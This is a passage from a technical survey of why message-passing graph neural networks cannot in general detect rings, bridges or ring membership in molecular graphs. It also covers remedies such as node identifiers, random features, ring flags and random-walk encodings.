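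$$a_v^{(t)}=\min\Big(1,\ \max\big(0,\ \textstyle\sum_{u\in N(v)}a_u^{(t-1)}-1\big)\Big).$$

This procedure removes end atoms, then the atoms that have become ends, and so on. An atom on a ring always keeps its two neighbours on the ring, so the procedure never removes it. If any atoms remain when the procedure stops, each has at least two remaining neighbours. A walk among them that never turns straight back must revisit an atom, which closes a ring. The graph therefore has a ring exactly when some atom remains.

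In sodium benzoate, the first round of pruning removes the sodium and both oxygens, and the second removes the carbon between the oxygens, leaving the six ring carbons. In cholesterol, which has four fused rings and a branched side chain, six rounds leave only the 17 ring carbons. A chain of $n$ atoms takes about $n/2$ rounds, so the number of layers must grow with the longest chain in the data.

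This procedure removes only atoms that are on no ring, but it can also leave such atoms in place. For example, it leaves the CH₂ group of dicyclopropylmethane because the group has a ring on each side. If the procedure removes either end of a bond, that bond is a bridge. Any bridge that keeps both ends has a ring on each side, and the covering construction turns it into a ring bond with the same colours in a larger graph. A network that classifies the bridge correctly must therefore misclassify that ring bond, so no network can reliably do better than this procedure.

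### Ring length, girth and diameter

In *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020) proved that message-passing networks cannot decide several properties of whole graphs. Here, a network decides a property if its outputs differ for any two graphs that differ in the property. Computing a property requires at least this much, so a network that cannot decide a property cannot compute it either. The properties include the girth (the length of the shortest ring), the circumference (the length of the longest), the total number of rings, and whether two rings share an edge. They also include the diameter (the largest distance between two nodes), the radius (the smallest distance within which some node reaches all others), and whether the graph has $k$ nodes that are all neighbours of one another.

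For most of the list, Garg and colleagues use the same two graphs, one made of two separate rings of four nodes and the other a single ring of eight. The labels run A, B, C, D around each small ring and A, B, C, D, A, B, C, D around the large one. In both graphs, every A has a B and a D as neighbours, and the other labels match in the same way, so the colours agree in every round. Node labels therefore do not help here, even though no label occurs twice in a small ring. The first graph has two rings and a girth and circumference of 4, while the second has one ring and a girth and circumference of 8.

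The diameter and radius of the first graph are infinite because it is disconnected, but message passing cannot compute them for connected graphs either. Bicyclo[3.3.0]octane, which consists of two five-membered rings with a common bond, has diameter 4 and radius 2. Bicyclobutyl, which consists of two four-membered rings joined by a bond, has the same colours but diameter 5 and radius 3. Decalin and bicyclopentyl also have the same colours but differ in the other ring properties. Decalin has girth 6, circumference 10 and 3 rings in total, while bicyclopentyl has girth 5, circumference 5 and 2 rings. Only decalin has two rings that share a bond.

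Garg and colleagues show that their impossibility results still hold for networks in which each node numbers its neighbours, if the numbering is unfavourable. DimeNet, a network for molecules that also uses the angles between edges, can separate a flat square from a flat octagon. To construct graphs it cannot separate, they put the two rings of four on opposite faces of a cube and run the ring of eight along the cube's edges. All edges then have the same length and all angles are 90°, so DimeNet gives the two graphs the same output if its messages travel only along the edges. The angles between neighbouring planes differ, and they propose adding these angles to the messages.

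These proofs apply directly only to properties of the whole graph, not to single atoms or bonds. Network depth is a separate limit for girth. According to *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019), approximating girth within a factor of 3/2 can take a number of layers that grows with the size of the graph if the width stays fixed.

### Counting rings and other patterns

The number of rings of a given length in a graph depends on what counts as an occurrence. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes counting subgraphs, which may leave out edges between their nodes, from counting induced subgraphs, which must include all of them. The ten-atom ring around the outside of naphthalene is a subgraph but not an induced subgraph, because it leaves out the bond that the two six-atom rings share.

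Chen and colleagues prove that message passing cannot count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. For a ring of length four or more, the construction starts with two copies of the ring and picks two nodes, 1 and 3, that are not neighbours. The first graph adds an edge between 1 and 3 within each copy, while the second joins node 1 of each copy to node 3 of the other. Every node has neighbours with the same colours in both graphs, so message passing cannot distinguish the graphs. The second graph still contains both original rings as induced copies, but the first contains none, because each component has the same number of nodes as the ring and one extra edge. In a triangle all nodes are neighbours, so the construction instead compares two triangles with the hexagon formed by removing an edge from each and reconnecting the loose ends across the copies.

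Message passing can still count some plain subgraphs. Chen and colleagues prove that it can count stars, which consist of one centre and some number of leaves, even if nodes and edges have features. Without features, the number of stars with $s$ leaves is $\sum_v\binom{d_v}{s}$, which depends only on the node degrees $d_v$. For example, decalin and bicyclopentyl both contain $2\cdot3+8\cdot1=14$ stars with two leaves.

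Jegelka summarises the result as a failure to count induced patterns of three or more nodes "except star-shaped patterns", but the exception applies only to counting subgraphs that need not be induced. A star with two leaves is a chain of three nodes. A hexagon contains six of these chains as subgraphs, and so does a pair of triangles. All six are induced in the hexagon, but none are in the triangles, because the two ends of each chain are neighbours.

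*On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues, 2018) identifies every pattern whose number of copies follows from the colours in graphs without features. Apart from isolated nodes, which make no difference, these patterns are the stars and the pair of separate edges. Decalin, for example, has 11 edges, and 14 pairs of them share a node, so it has $\binom{11}{2}-14=41$ separate pairs. For three more patterns, each made up of two or three separate short chains, the colours determine whether the pattern occurs but not how many copies there are. Neither group includes a ring of any length.

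For a ring of length $k$ on its own, the proof is the earlier comparison of two rings of length $k$ with one ring of length $2k$. Arvind and colleagues extend this to every pattern that contains a ring, such as a five-membered ring with a side chain. Suppose the pattern has $v$ nodes and a ring of length $k$. One graph consists of copies of the complete graph on $v$ nodes, which contains the pattern. The other consists of copies of a graph in which every node also has $v-1$ neighbours but every ring is longer than $k$, so the pattern cannot occur. With suitable numbers of copies, the two graphs have the same number of nodes, and every node in both has the same colour.

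Message passing also cannot count some patterns without rings. For example, a hexagon contains six chains of four nodes, and two triangles contain none. A homomorphism may send several nodes of a pattern to the same node of a graph, so the number of copies of a pattern follows from the homomorphism counts of the pattern and of all the smaller graphs made by merging its nodes. Merging the leaves of a star gives only smaller stars, which are trees, and colours determine the homomorphism counts of trees. Merging the two ends of a four-node chain gives a triangle, whose count the colours do not determine. Arvind and colleagues observe that the countable patterns are exactly those for which no such merger creates a ring. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability and Game Comonads for Restricted Conjunction and Requantification* (2025) gives a related characterisation of the counts that higher-dimensional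 versions of the test detect after a fixed number of rounds.

Chen and colleagues point out that these results are worst-case statements. The results show that no network counts the pattern correctly on all graphs, but they do not predict the average error on a particular collection of graphs.

### Ring membership as bridge detection

None of these counting results directly addresses whether a particular atom or bond is on a ring. That question amounts to finding the bridges, so it belongs to the theory of biconnectivity, which concerns the nodes and edges whose removal disconnects a graph. In *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined which networks can answer such questions. They expected the task to be easy because finding bridges by depth-first search takes about as much computation as one message-passing layer.

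A cut edge is another name for a bridge, and a cut vertex is a node whose removal increases the number of connected components. A colouring procedure identifies cut edges if the end nodes of a cut edge never have the same pair of colours as the end nodes of an edge that is not a cut edge, whether in the same graph or another. This definition fits the way a bond classifier works. An easier task is to determine whether a graph has any cut edges. The hardest is to recover the tree that remains when each group of nodes not separated by a cut edge is shrunk to a point.

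Zhang and colleagues prove that message passing fails at all of these tasks, using two families of graphs. For any $m\ge3$, the first family pairs two graphs: a ring of $2m$ nodes that has an extra edge between two opposite nodes, and two rings of $m$ nodes joined by an edge. The extra edge is on a ring and the joining edge is a bridge, but the ends of both edges have the same colours. With $m=5$, these graphs are decalin and bicyclopentyl. With $m=3$, they are bicyclo[2.2.0]hexane and bicyclopropyl, which have only six carbons each. In *Message Detouring*, Wei, Dan and Wu (2024) illustrate the problem with a similarly small pair. They count the detours of an edge, meaning the other paths between its ends, and find two in one graph and none in the other.

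Graphs in the second family have an additional node. In the simplest case, it sits in the middle of the extra edge in one graph and of the bridge in the other. With $m=5$, this gives bicyclo[4.4.1]undecane and dicyclopentylmethane, the pair in which atom $x$ lies on a ring in only one molecule. With $m=3$, it gives norbornane and dicyclopropylmethane, which both have the formula C₇H₁₂. A network therefore cannot distinguish the CH₂ group that bridges the six-membered ring of norbornane from the CH₂ group that links the two triangles of dicyclopropylmethane. A global readout does not help either, because the two graphs have the same colour counts.

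An atom can be a cut vertex, on a ring, both or neither. The carbon shared by the two triangles of spiropentane is both. The methyl carbon of toluene is neither, because removing an end atom disconnects nothing. The carbons of benzene are on a ring but are not cut vertices, while the CH₂ group of dicyclopropylmethane is a cut vertex on no ring. An atom with at least two bonds that is on no ring is always a cut vertex, because all its bonds are bridges, but a cut vertex can also be on a ring. Knowing all the cut vertices therefore does not determine which atoms are on rings, whereas knowing all the bridges does.

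In another pair from the second family, one graph joins every other node of an eight-node ring to a central node, and the other joins two opposite nodes from each of two four-node rings to a central node. Message passing gives the centre the same colour in both graphs, although it is a cut vertex only in the second. The centre is on rings in both, so the pair is a counterexample for cut vertices but not for ring membership.

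Message passing is not the only design that fails. The results of Zhang and colleagues also cover several networks that others had developed to go beyond colour refinement:

- Graph Substructure Networks add to each node the number of small patterns that contain it. They fail for any fixed set of connected patterns, because the two families include graphs whose rings are all longer than the largest pattern. Patterns with rings then do not occur, and patterns without rings occur equally often at matching nodes.
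- Cellular networks let messages pass through rings or cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all neighbours. If they include only rings up to a fixed length, the same graphs defeat them.
- GraphSNN uses the overlap between the neighbourhoods of two adjacent nodes. In a graph without triangles, the overlap is only the edge itself, so the network can do no more than colour refinement.

The first two designs fail only when long rings are present. If the longest ring in a collection of molecules has eight atoms and a network receives the number of rings of every length up to eight at each atom, the input already shows which atoms are in rings. Plain message passing cannot distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, but a network with counts of six-membered rings can.

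Zhang and colleagues also prove that some designs can find bridges, including networks that mark each node in turn and exchange information between the marked copies of the graph, networks that colour pairs of nodes with enough interaction between the pairs, and their own design, which uses distances between all nodes. Shortest-path distances are enough to find bridges but not cut vertices.

### When ring membership becomes computable

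Every message-passing network misclassifies an atom or bond in some graph, by the impossibility theorem, but it may still succeed on a particular collection of graphs. On a finite collection, a network can classify every atom correctly exactly when atoms of the same colour never differ in ring membership. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for counts: if a family of networks can separate all graphs with different counts, then adding a multilayer perceptron lets it approximate the counts on a finite collection. The same argument works for atoms. A suitable network gives different embeddings to atoms of different colours, and since there are only finitely many embeddings, a perceptron can assign the right answer to each.

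Restricting the shape of the graphs can guarantee this condition even for infinitely many graphs. If no bridge has a ring on each side, all the rings of a molecule form one connected system, as in toluene, decalin, spiropentane and cholesterol. Repeatedly removing atoms with only one bond then leaves exactly the ring atoms, and a bond is on a ring exactly when both its ends remain. A network needs enough layers to cover the longest side chain but no additional information.

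Limiting the number of atoms helps in a similar way, but only at very small sizes. A bridge with a ring on each side needs at least six atoms, three for each ring. Removing loose ends therefore classifies every bond correctly in graphs of up to five nodes. It classifies every atom correctly in graphs of up to six, since an atom between two rings needs a seventh node. Both bounds are sharp, because bicyclopropyl (six carbons) and dicyclopropylmethane (seven) are look-alikes of molecules with the same number of atoms. For larger molecules, a size limit caps the number of layers needed but does not remove the failures.

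Atom types can separate some pairs of molecules. Replacing one carbon next to the central bond of decalin with nitrogen gives decahydroquinoline, and the same change to bicyclopentyl gives 2-cyclopentylpyrrolidine. Starting from the carbon on the central bond that is next to the nitrogen, a walk around the ring reaches the nitrogen from the other side after five steps in decahydroquinoline and four in 2-cyclopentylpyrrolidine. Four layers are therefore enough to distinguish the central bonds. But replacing the matching carbon in the other ring as well gives decahydro-1,5-naphthyridine and 2,2′-bipyrrolidine, which have the same colours because the partner exchange that relates decalin to bicyclopentyl now swaps one nitrogen for another.

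Adding bond types to the inputs does not always solve the problem. Biphenyl has the same formula, C₁₂H₁₀, as heptalene, which consists of two seven-membered rings that share a bond. If the inputs describe the bonds as alternating single and double bonds, the two molecules still have the same colours, and the central bond is single in both. An aromaticity feature separates them, because biphenyl is aromatic and heptalene is not. But chemistry software has to find the rings before it can assign aromaticity, so this feature relies on a ring search done outside the network.

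None of these cases contradicts the theorem, because each excludes the graphs on which the network would fail. For example, a network can classify every bond correctly in a collection that contains bicyclopentyl but not decalin or any other look-alike. The same network must misclassify the central bond of decalin as a bridge.

### The properties side by side

In this table, "yes" means that some message-passing network with enough layers computes the property on all graphs of the stated kind, without using node or edge features. For each "no", the last column gives two graphs with the same colours but different answers.

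| Property | Computable? | Method or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Any ring, connected graph | Yes | Edges ≥ nodes; one layer |
| Any ring, connected or not | Yes, for graphs of limited size | Remove loose ends |
| Number of independent rings, connected graph | Yes | Edges − nodes + 1; sum readout |
| Number of independent rings, components unknown | No | Hexagon: 1; two triangles: 2 |
| Connectedness | No | Hexagon: yes; two triangles: no |
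| Number of rings of length $k$ | No | One ring of length $2k$: 0; two of length $k$: 2 |
| Total number of rings | No | Decalin: 3; bicyclopentyl: 2 |
| Girth | No | Decalin: 6; bicyclopentyl: 5 |
| Circumference | No | Decalin: 10; bicyclopentyl: 5 |
| Diameter | No | Bicyclo[3.3.0]octane: 4; bicyclobutyl: 5 |
| Ring membership of a bond | No | Central bond of bicyclo[2.2.0]hexane: yes; of bicyclopropyl: no |
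| Ring membership of an atom | No | Bridging CH₂ of norbornane: yes; linking CH₂ of dicyclopropylmethane: no |
| Whether an atom is a cut vertex | No | The same two CH₂ groups: no; yes |

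## Unique node identifiers and the limits that remain

If every atom has a unique identifier as an input, the covering argument fails and a message-passing network can find rings. However, the identifiers are arbitrary, and each edge can carry only a limited amount of information.

### Collecting the named bonds

With names, each atom can build up a list of bonds. In the first layer it receives its neighbours' names and records its own bonds. In each later layer it merges its list with those of its neighbours. In dicyclopropylmethane and its double cover, the CH₂ groups $m$ and $m_1$ collect these bonds:

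| Layer | New bonds for $m$ | New bonds for $m_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ma$, $md$ | $m_1a_1$, $m_1d_1$ |
| 2 | $ab$, $ac$, $de$, $df$ | $a_1b_1$, $a_1c_1$, $d_1e_1$, $d_1f_1$ |
| 3 | $bc$, $ef$ | $b_1c_2$, $b_2c_1$, $e_1f_2$, $e_2f_1$ |
| 4 | none | $c_2a_2$, $b_2a_2$, $e_2d_2$, $f_2d_2$ |
| 5 | none | $a_2m_2$, $d_2m_2$ |

The lists differ from the third layer on, where $m$'s list includes one bond between the neighbours of $a$ and $m_1$'s list includes two bonds with four different ends. UPD can be any function, so it can run a depth-first search on each list and determine that $ma$ is a bridge and $m_1a_1$ is on a ring.

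After $\lceil k/2 \rceil$ layers, every atom on a ring of length $k$ has the whole ring in its list. Three layers are therefore enough to classify every atom in a collection of molecules if each ring atom lies on a ring of at most six atoms. The atom $m_1$ needs five layers because its shortest ring has ten atoms.

*What graph neural networks cannot learn* shows more generally that a network can compute anything about a connected graph that a computer can, if the nodes have unique names, the layers can compute any computable function, the vectors can be as wide as necessary, and there are at least as many layers as the graph's diameter. That many layers is enough if each node starts with a list of its own edges, but a node that starts with only its name may need one more. In a triangle, for example, starting from names alone, one layer gives each corner its own two edges but not the edge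 between the other two.

### A method with short messages

The list of bonds can grow long, but detecting ring membership doesn't require all of it. Suppose each atom $i$ has a random number $x_i$ as its name. The atoms pass on the smallest number they have received, and the atom with the smallest number becomes the root. Every other atom chooses a neighbour one step closer to the root as its parent, which gives a spanning tree. Each bond $ij$ outside the tree then adds $x_ix_j$ to the total of one end and subtracts it from the total of the other. The totals then move up the tree, with each atom adding its children's totals to its own.

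If both ends of such a bond lie in the part of the tree that hangs from an atom $v$, their contributions cancel in $v$'s total, so the total includes only bonds that connect this part to the rest of the molecule by another route. If there are none, the total is zero and the bond from $v$ to its parent is a bridge. Otherwise that bond is on a ring, and the total is almost certainly not zero.

In toluene, with the methyl carbon as the root, the tree can leave out the bond between atoms 5 and 6. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.8, atom 5 starts with 0.4, atom 6 with −0.4 and all others with 0. The final totals are 0.4 for atoms 3, 4 and 5, −0.4 for atoms 6 and 7, and 0 for atom 2, so only the methyl bond is a bridge. The method stores a few numbers per atom and needs roughly twice as many layers as the graph's diameter.

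### Answers that depend on arbitrary names

If a network takes unique node identifiers as inputs, its answers may depend on how the atoms are numbered. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* tested whether networks could detect rings of four nodes. Networks given no node inputs, or only node degrees, could not fit even the training graphs. Networks given identifiers solved the task when the identifiers stayed the same across all graphs, but did not generalise when they changed from graph to graph. The fixed identifiers worked because all the graphs had the same set of nodes, whereas different molecules have no common numbering.

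Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* that a network whose every layer ignores node identifiers can compute only what it could without them. To benefit from identifiers, the inner layers must use them, and only the final output should be independent of them. To detect triangles, they construct a network whose first two layers pass identifiers along and whose third layer only checks whether two identifiers are equal.

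Networks normally use continuous functions, which have trouble checking equality because a small enough change in the input changes the output only slightly. Suppose a continuous network gives a positive output to every atom on a ring and a negative output to every other atom, whatever distinct real numbers are used as names. Name the atoms of dicyclopropylmethane, and give the two copies of each atom in the double cover distinct names that are both very close to the original's. If the names agreed exactly, $m$ and $m_1$ would have the same negative output. If they are close enough, the output for $m_1$ is still negative, although $m_1$ is on a ring.

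Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, proved a general form of this result for networks with sum aggregation. If the layers are continuous, the answer does not depend on which identifiers the nodes receive, and the output is never exactly zero, then identifiers add nothing to what the network can compute. Even if the output can be zero and zero counts as a "no", such a network cannot decide whether a node lies on a triangle.

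The limit disappears if the layers can use discontinuous functions, or if any two distinct names differ by at least a fixed amount. For example, if the names $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, a small ReLU network can compute $\max(0,\,1-|a-b|)$, which is 1 if the names are equal and 0 otherwise.

### Random node features

Atoms have no natural identifiers, so a common solution is to assign them at random. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020), in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, give every node a new random value each time the network runs. The values carry no information, but a repeated value can reveal a ring. A three-step walk can return to its start only by going round a triangle, so if a node is on a triangle, its own value reappears three steps away. Similarly, a five-step walk can return to its start in bicyclopentyl but not in decalin.

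Two nodes can also share a value by chance. If every node has three neighbours, the three-step walks from a node on no triangle end at up to 15 different nodes. Sato and colleagues used 100 possible values in their experiments. With that many, the probability that at least one of the 15 nodes has the same value as the starting node is about 14%. Giving each node two independent values reduces this probability to about 0.15%. Since only nearby nodes need different values, the number of possible values does not have to grow with the graph. Sato and colleagues proved that, for graphs of limited degree, one network can recognise any local structure with high probability in graphs of any size.

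In one triangle experiment, every node had degree 3, so an ordinary graph isomorphism network (GIN) gave all nodes the same embedding. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random node on a triangle above a random node on none, was 0.500, the same as guessing. A GIN with random features scored 0.908, and 0.926 on test graphs with 100 nodes instead of 20.

Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, proved a stronger result for networks with global readouts. For any function of graphs with at most $n$ nodes that does not depend on the numbering, some network with random inputs comes as close as desired to the right value, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The random values almost always make all the nodes distinct, and the two-variable logic from the earlier section can then describe the graph completely.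 For example, if each node of a triangle has its own colour, two variables are enough to describe the triangle instead of three, because separate statements can say that the red node has a blue neighbour, the blue node a green one and the green node a red one. The resulting network may be enormous because it treats every possible graph as a separate case.

Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, proved a similar theorem for an architecture that includes the GCN and the GIN as special cases. The theorem covers directed graphs of a fixed size whose nodes and edges have features.

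Random features preserve equivariance only on average. In a single run, the six carbons of benzene may get different outputs. But renumbering the atoms does not change the distribution of the random features, so the average over all possible draws is the same for all six. Averaging a finite number of runs leaves noise inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many runs. Gonon and colleagues suggest this averaging as a remedy for overfitting to the random values and prove that the averaged networks can still approximate every permutation-equivariant function.

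### Learning to use random features

Abboud and colleagues built 600 pairs of graphs in which colour refinement cannot tell the two graphs in a pair apart. Each graph encodes a logical formula, and the task is to decide whether the formula can be true. A GCN without random inputs must score exactly 50% on these pairs, while GCNs with random inputs scored between 96.6% and 98.0%. But the GCNs with random inputs were sensitive to the learning rate and other settings, and they needed more than 100 passes through the training data, compared with about 10 for a network that computes a vector for each group of three nodes.

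In a second dataset, Abboud and colleagues altered half of the pairs so that colour refinement could distinguish the two graphs in each. A network with only random inputs stayed below 60% accuracy on the altered pairs because it had lost the node types. A network solved both kinds of pair when half of each input vector was random and the other half kept the node types.

Training does not always teach a network to ignore the particular values of random node identifiers. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues gave each node 64 random numbers and drew new ones throughout training, which should have this effect. To test this, they redrew the numbers 10,000 times and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. In most cases, the predictions became less consistent as training progressed. On a molecular dataset about inhibiting HIV, one network's AUC fell from 70.3 to 56.4 out of 100 when they added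 random features.

Their remedy, ICON, runs the network with two sets of random numbers and adds a penalty for differences between the final embeddings. It raised the AUC on the HIV dataset to 68.6, still slightly below the network without names. They also trained a GIN to find nodes on triangles in graphs with 100 nodes:

| Input to the GIN | Accuracy on similar graphs | Accuracy on denser graphs |
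|---|---|---|
| Constant | 76.1% | 56.3% |
| Random features | 72.2% | 55.0% |
| Random features with ICON | 91.0% | 71.2% |

Random features alone gave no improvement here, unlike in the experiments of Sato and colleagues. One possible reason is that they used 1,000 training graphs in which only the random values could distinguish nodes. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues generated only 100 graphs, and the nodes had varying degrees, so a network could do fairly well without learning to compare identifiers.

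### Depth times width

Even with unique names, a network that is too small cannot find rings of a given length in every graph. Let $d$ be the number of layers, $w$ the number of entries in each node's vector and $n$ the number of nodes. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* proves that, in the worst case, detecting a ring of even length $k\ge4$ requires

$$d\cdot w\ \ge\ C\,\frac{\sqrt n}{\log n}$$

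for some constant $C$. For odd lengths from 5, the bound is proportional to $n/\log n$. Going from 100 to 10,000 nodes multiplies the required product by 5 for even rings and by 50 for odd ones. These bounds apply to networks without a readout or random numbers, but they hold however powerful the functions in each layer are.

The proof relies on a result about two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a secret string of $q$ bits, and they want to know whether both strings have a 1 in the same position. In the worst case, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to $q$, whatever method they use.

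For an even ring length $k$ of at least 6, Alice and Bob build a graph from their strings. Alice has two groups of $p=\sqrt q$ nodes each, and each of the $q$ bits corresponds to a pair with one node from each group. For each 1 in her string, she connects the corresponding pair by a path of $k/2-1$ edges. Bob does the same with his own string and nodes, and an edge connects each of Alice's $2p$ nodes to Bob's corresponding node. If both strings have a 1 in the same position, Alice's path, Bob's path and two connecting edges form a ring of length $k$. All other rings are longer.

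A network that detects rings of length $k$ therefore solves Alice and Bob's problem. To simulate the network, they each compute the vectors of their own nodes and exchange only the messages on the $2p$ connecting edges. Each message contains about $w\log n$ bits, so over $d$ layers they exchange a number of bits proportional to $d\cdot p\cdot w\log n$. This number must be at least proportional to $p^2$, so $d\cdot w$ must be at least proportional to $p/\log n$. The paths contain up to about $p^2$ nodes, so $p$ is about $\sqrt n$.

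Unlike molecules, these graphs have nodes with very many neighbours. If no atom has more than four neighbours, each atom's list contains at most $4+12+36=52$ bonds after three layers, so a network of fixed depth and width can find six-membered rings in molecules of any size. The bounds also concern rings of one particular length. The spanning-tree method finds all ring bonds with only a few numbers per atom, because it does not need to determine ring lengths.

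The paper also tested the bound for rings of length 4 by training 240 networks on graphs with 8 to 44 nodes. Some classified every test graph correctly when the graphs had up to 16 nodes. None exceeded 95% accuracy on larger graphs, and the best stayed below 80% at the largest size. Almost every network whose product $d\cdot w$ exceeded a threshold for its graph size succeeded, whether it was deep or wide. The trend fits the theory, but these experiments cannot confirm a lower bound, because a smaller network might succeed with better training.

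### Telling whole graphs apart

The same communication argument applies to identifying an entire graph. *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?* (Loukas, 2020) defines a network's communication capacity as the most information it can send between two separate sets of nodes. Without a global state, this is at most the number of edges that must be cut to separate the sets, times the message size summed over all layers.

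There are so many connected graphs on $v$ nodes that specifying one takes about $v^2/2$ bits. When two such graphs are joined by a single edge, the network has to send a description of one half across that edge, so the required capacity grows with the square of the number of nodes. There are far fewer trees, and specifying one takes only about 1.56 bits per node, so for trees the required capacity grows linearly. Loukas proves that both results hold on average over random graphs of these kinds, as well as in the worst case.

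To test this, Loukas built 12 datasets from such pairs of halves, four with general connected graphs of 6 to 12 nodes and eight with trees of 8 to 22 nodes. Each node had a unique name, and the network had to identify the graph regardless of how its nodes were numbered. Loukas trained 420 GINs, 35 on each dataset, with 2 to 8 layers and widths from 1 to 16. For general graphs with 6, 8, 10 and 12 nodes, reaching 99% accuracy took capacities of 4, 8, 24 and 112. Networks below the theoretical bound also did poorly on the training graphs, so poor generalisation does not explain their failure. Loukas concludes that networks of practical size can identify general graphs of at most a few dozen nodes.

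### Over-squashing

Distance also causes over-squashing, which Taha, Chapman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Demystifying Topological Message-Passing with Relational Structures* as the compression of an exponentially growing number of messages into vectors of fixed size. In a tree where every node has two children, $2^t$ nodes lie $t$ levels below the root. If the root needs one bit from each node on a level, a vector of 64 numbers with 32 bits each can hold 2,048 bits, which is enough for level 11 but not for level 12.

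The RingTransfer test measures whether information survives a long distance. In a ring of $2r$ nodes, one node carries a label that the opposite node must output, and the label needs $r$ layers to reach it. On a ring, a GCN with weight 1 and no nonlinearity replaces each node's value with the average of its own value and its two neighbours' values. After $r$ layers, the opposite node's value is an average over $3^r$ walks of $r$ steps, where a step may stay at the same node, and only two of these walks start at the labelled node. The label therefore contributes 0.8% of the result in a ring of 10 nodes and 0.003% in a ring of 20.

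Taha and colleagues prove a general bound on how strongly the input of node $u$ can affect the embedding of node $v$ after $t$ layers. For an ordinary graph, with the same limits on the functions in every layer, it has the form

$$\Big\lVert\frac{\partial h_v^{(t)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}\Big\rVert_1\ \le\ c^{\,t}\,(B^t)_{vu}.$$

Here $c$ limits how strongly one layer's functions respond to changes in their inputs, and $B$ is the adjacency matrix with the largest degree added to each diagonal entry. In the RingTransfer graph, the entry of $B^r$ for two opposite nodes is 2 for every $r$, while each row sums to $4^r$. Larger weights can amplify the label, but they also amplify all other signals.

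Over-squashing differs from the symmetry limit because suitable weights can solve RingTransfer. If all other inputs are 0, a GIN sum with $\epsilon=-1$ ignores each node's own value, and after $r$ layers the opposite node holds exactly twice the label. A network that fails the test has therefore not learned such weights. No weights let the network distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, although both molecules have only ten carbons and a diameter of 5.

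The two problems also have different remedies. Wider vectors or extra edges between distant nodes can reduce over-squashing, but wider vectors do not help the network tell look-alike nodes apart. Unique identifiers do, but they give the network more information to carry over the same edges. Both problems can affect the detection of ring membership when rings are long, since an atom on a 30-membered ring needs information from 15 bonds away. Extra edges would shorten that distance but create new rings, so the network must be able to distinguish the added edges from the original bonds.

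## Encodings, marked nodes and higher-order networks

Random identifiers let a network find rings, but its outputs are then equivariant only on average. Other remedies keep exact equivariance. Some add facts about the graph to the inputs, some run the network on altered copies of the graph, and some attach vectors to rings or pairs of atoms as well as to single atoms. The amount of computation they need varies widely, and many find only rings up to a certain length.

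### A ring flag

The remedy that needs the least computation is to run the depth-first search for bridges before the network and add the result to the inputs. Each bond gets a 1 if it is on a ring and a 0 if it is a bridge, and each atom gets a 1 if at least one of its bonds does. The search runs once per molecule, in time proportional to $n+m$, the number of atoms plus the number of bonds.

The ring-membership flag gives the answer directly, so the network only has to copy it. It also helps with other tasks, such as distinguishing decalin from bicyclopentyl. The central bond has the flag 1 in decalin and 0 in bicyclopentyl, so one layer that uses bond features can separate them.

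However, the flag does not encode ring length. Cubane and cuneane are cage molecules with the formula C₈H₈. In both, every carbon is bonded to three carbons and one hydrogen, and every bond between carbons is on a ring, so all flags are 1. Colour refinement therefore gives all 16 carbons the same colour, although cuneane contains three-membered rings and cubane does not. A task that depends on ring size needs a richer encoding.

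### Return probabilities

A random walk moves at each step to a neighbour of the current node, chosen uniformly at random. *Homomorphism Counts as Structural Encodings for Graph Learning* (2024) defines a node's random-walk encoding as the list of probabilities that a walk starting at that node is back there after 1, 2, …, $K$ steps. A walk that returns after $k$ steps is a homomorphism from a ring of length $k$, so the encoding supplies a kind of count that colour refinement lacks. Computing the encoding for all $n$ nodes of a graph with $m$ edges takes time proportional to $K\cdot n\cdot m$.

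In the 16-node graph, every node has three neighbours, so 81 equally likely four-step walks start at each node. From the centre, 15 of these walks return, all by retracing their steps: nine go out and back twice, and six go two steps out and come back the same way. Each neighbour of the centre also has 15 such walks, plus four that go round the two four-membered rings it lies on, one in each direction. The return probability is therefore 15/81 at the centre and 19/81 at its neighbours. At the other nodes it is 19/81 or 21/81, so a classifier given this probability can classify all 16 nodes correctly.

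A node with returning walks beyond the retracing ones is not always on a ring. A six-step walk from the centre can enter a block, go round a four-membered ring and come back, so the centre also has more returning walks than a node in a tree.

Return probabilities alone can fail to distinguish a ring atom from a chain atom. The end carbon of butane and any carbon of cyclohexane have the same return probability after every number of steps, for example 1/2 after two steps, 3/8 after four and 11/32 after six. This is because folding the hexagon along the line through the starting atom and the atom opposite it gives a chain of four atoms with the starting atom at one end. A random walk on the hexagon then becomes a random walk on the chain. Colour refinement separates these two atoms in its first round because they have different degrees, so the encoding works best as an addition to message passing.

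Even the combination fails on long rings. Suppose $K=20$, and consider two molecules. One has two 21-membered rings joined by a bond, and the other has a 42-membered ring with a bond between opposite atoms. No walk of 20 steps goes all the way round a ring in either molecule, so every returning walk retraces its steps. The return probabilities then depend only on the computation tree, which is the same at matching atoms. The network therefore gives the same answer for the two central bonds, although only the second is in a ring.

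A larger encoding lists the probabilities of going from each node to every other node. *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) proves that this encoding is strictly more expressive than the return probabilities. But the probabilities for a single pair of nodes can fail to show whether a bond is on a ring. *Simple Path Structural Encoding for Graph Transformers* (2025) shows that every pair of nodes in an even ring has the same probabilities as some pair in a chain. For example, going from one carbon of cyclohexane to its neighbour has the same probability, after any number of steps, as going from the second carbon of butane to the end carbon, although the first bond is on a ring and the second is a bridge. In butane the probabilities in the opposite direction are different, so a network that uses both directions can tell these two bonds apart.

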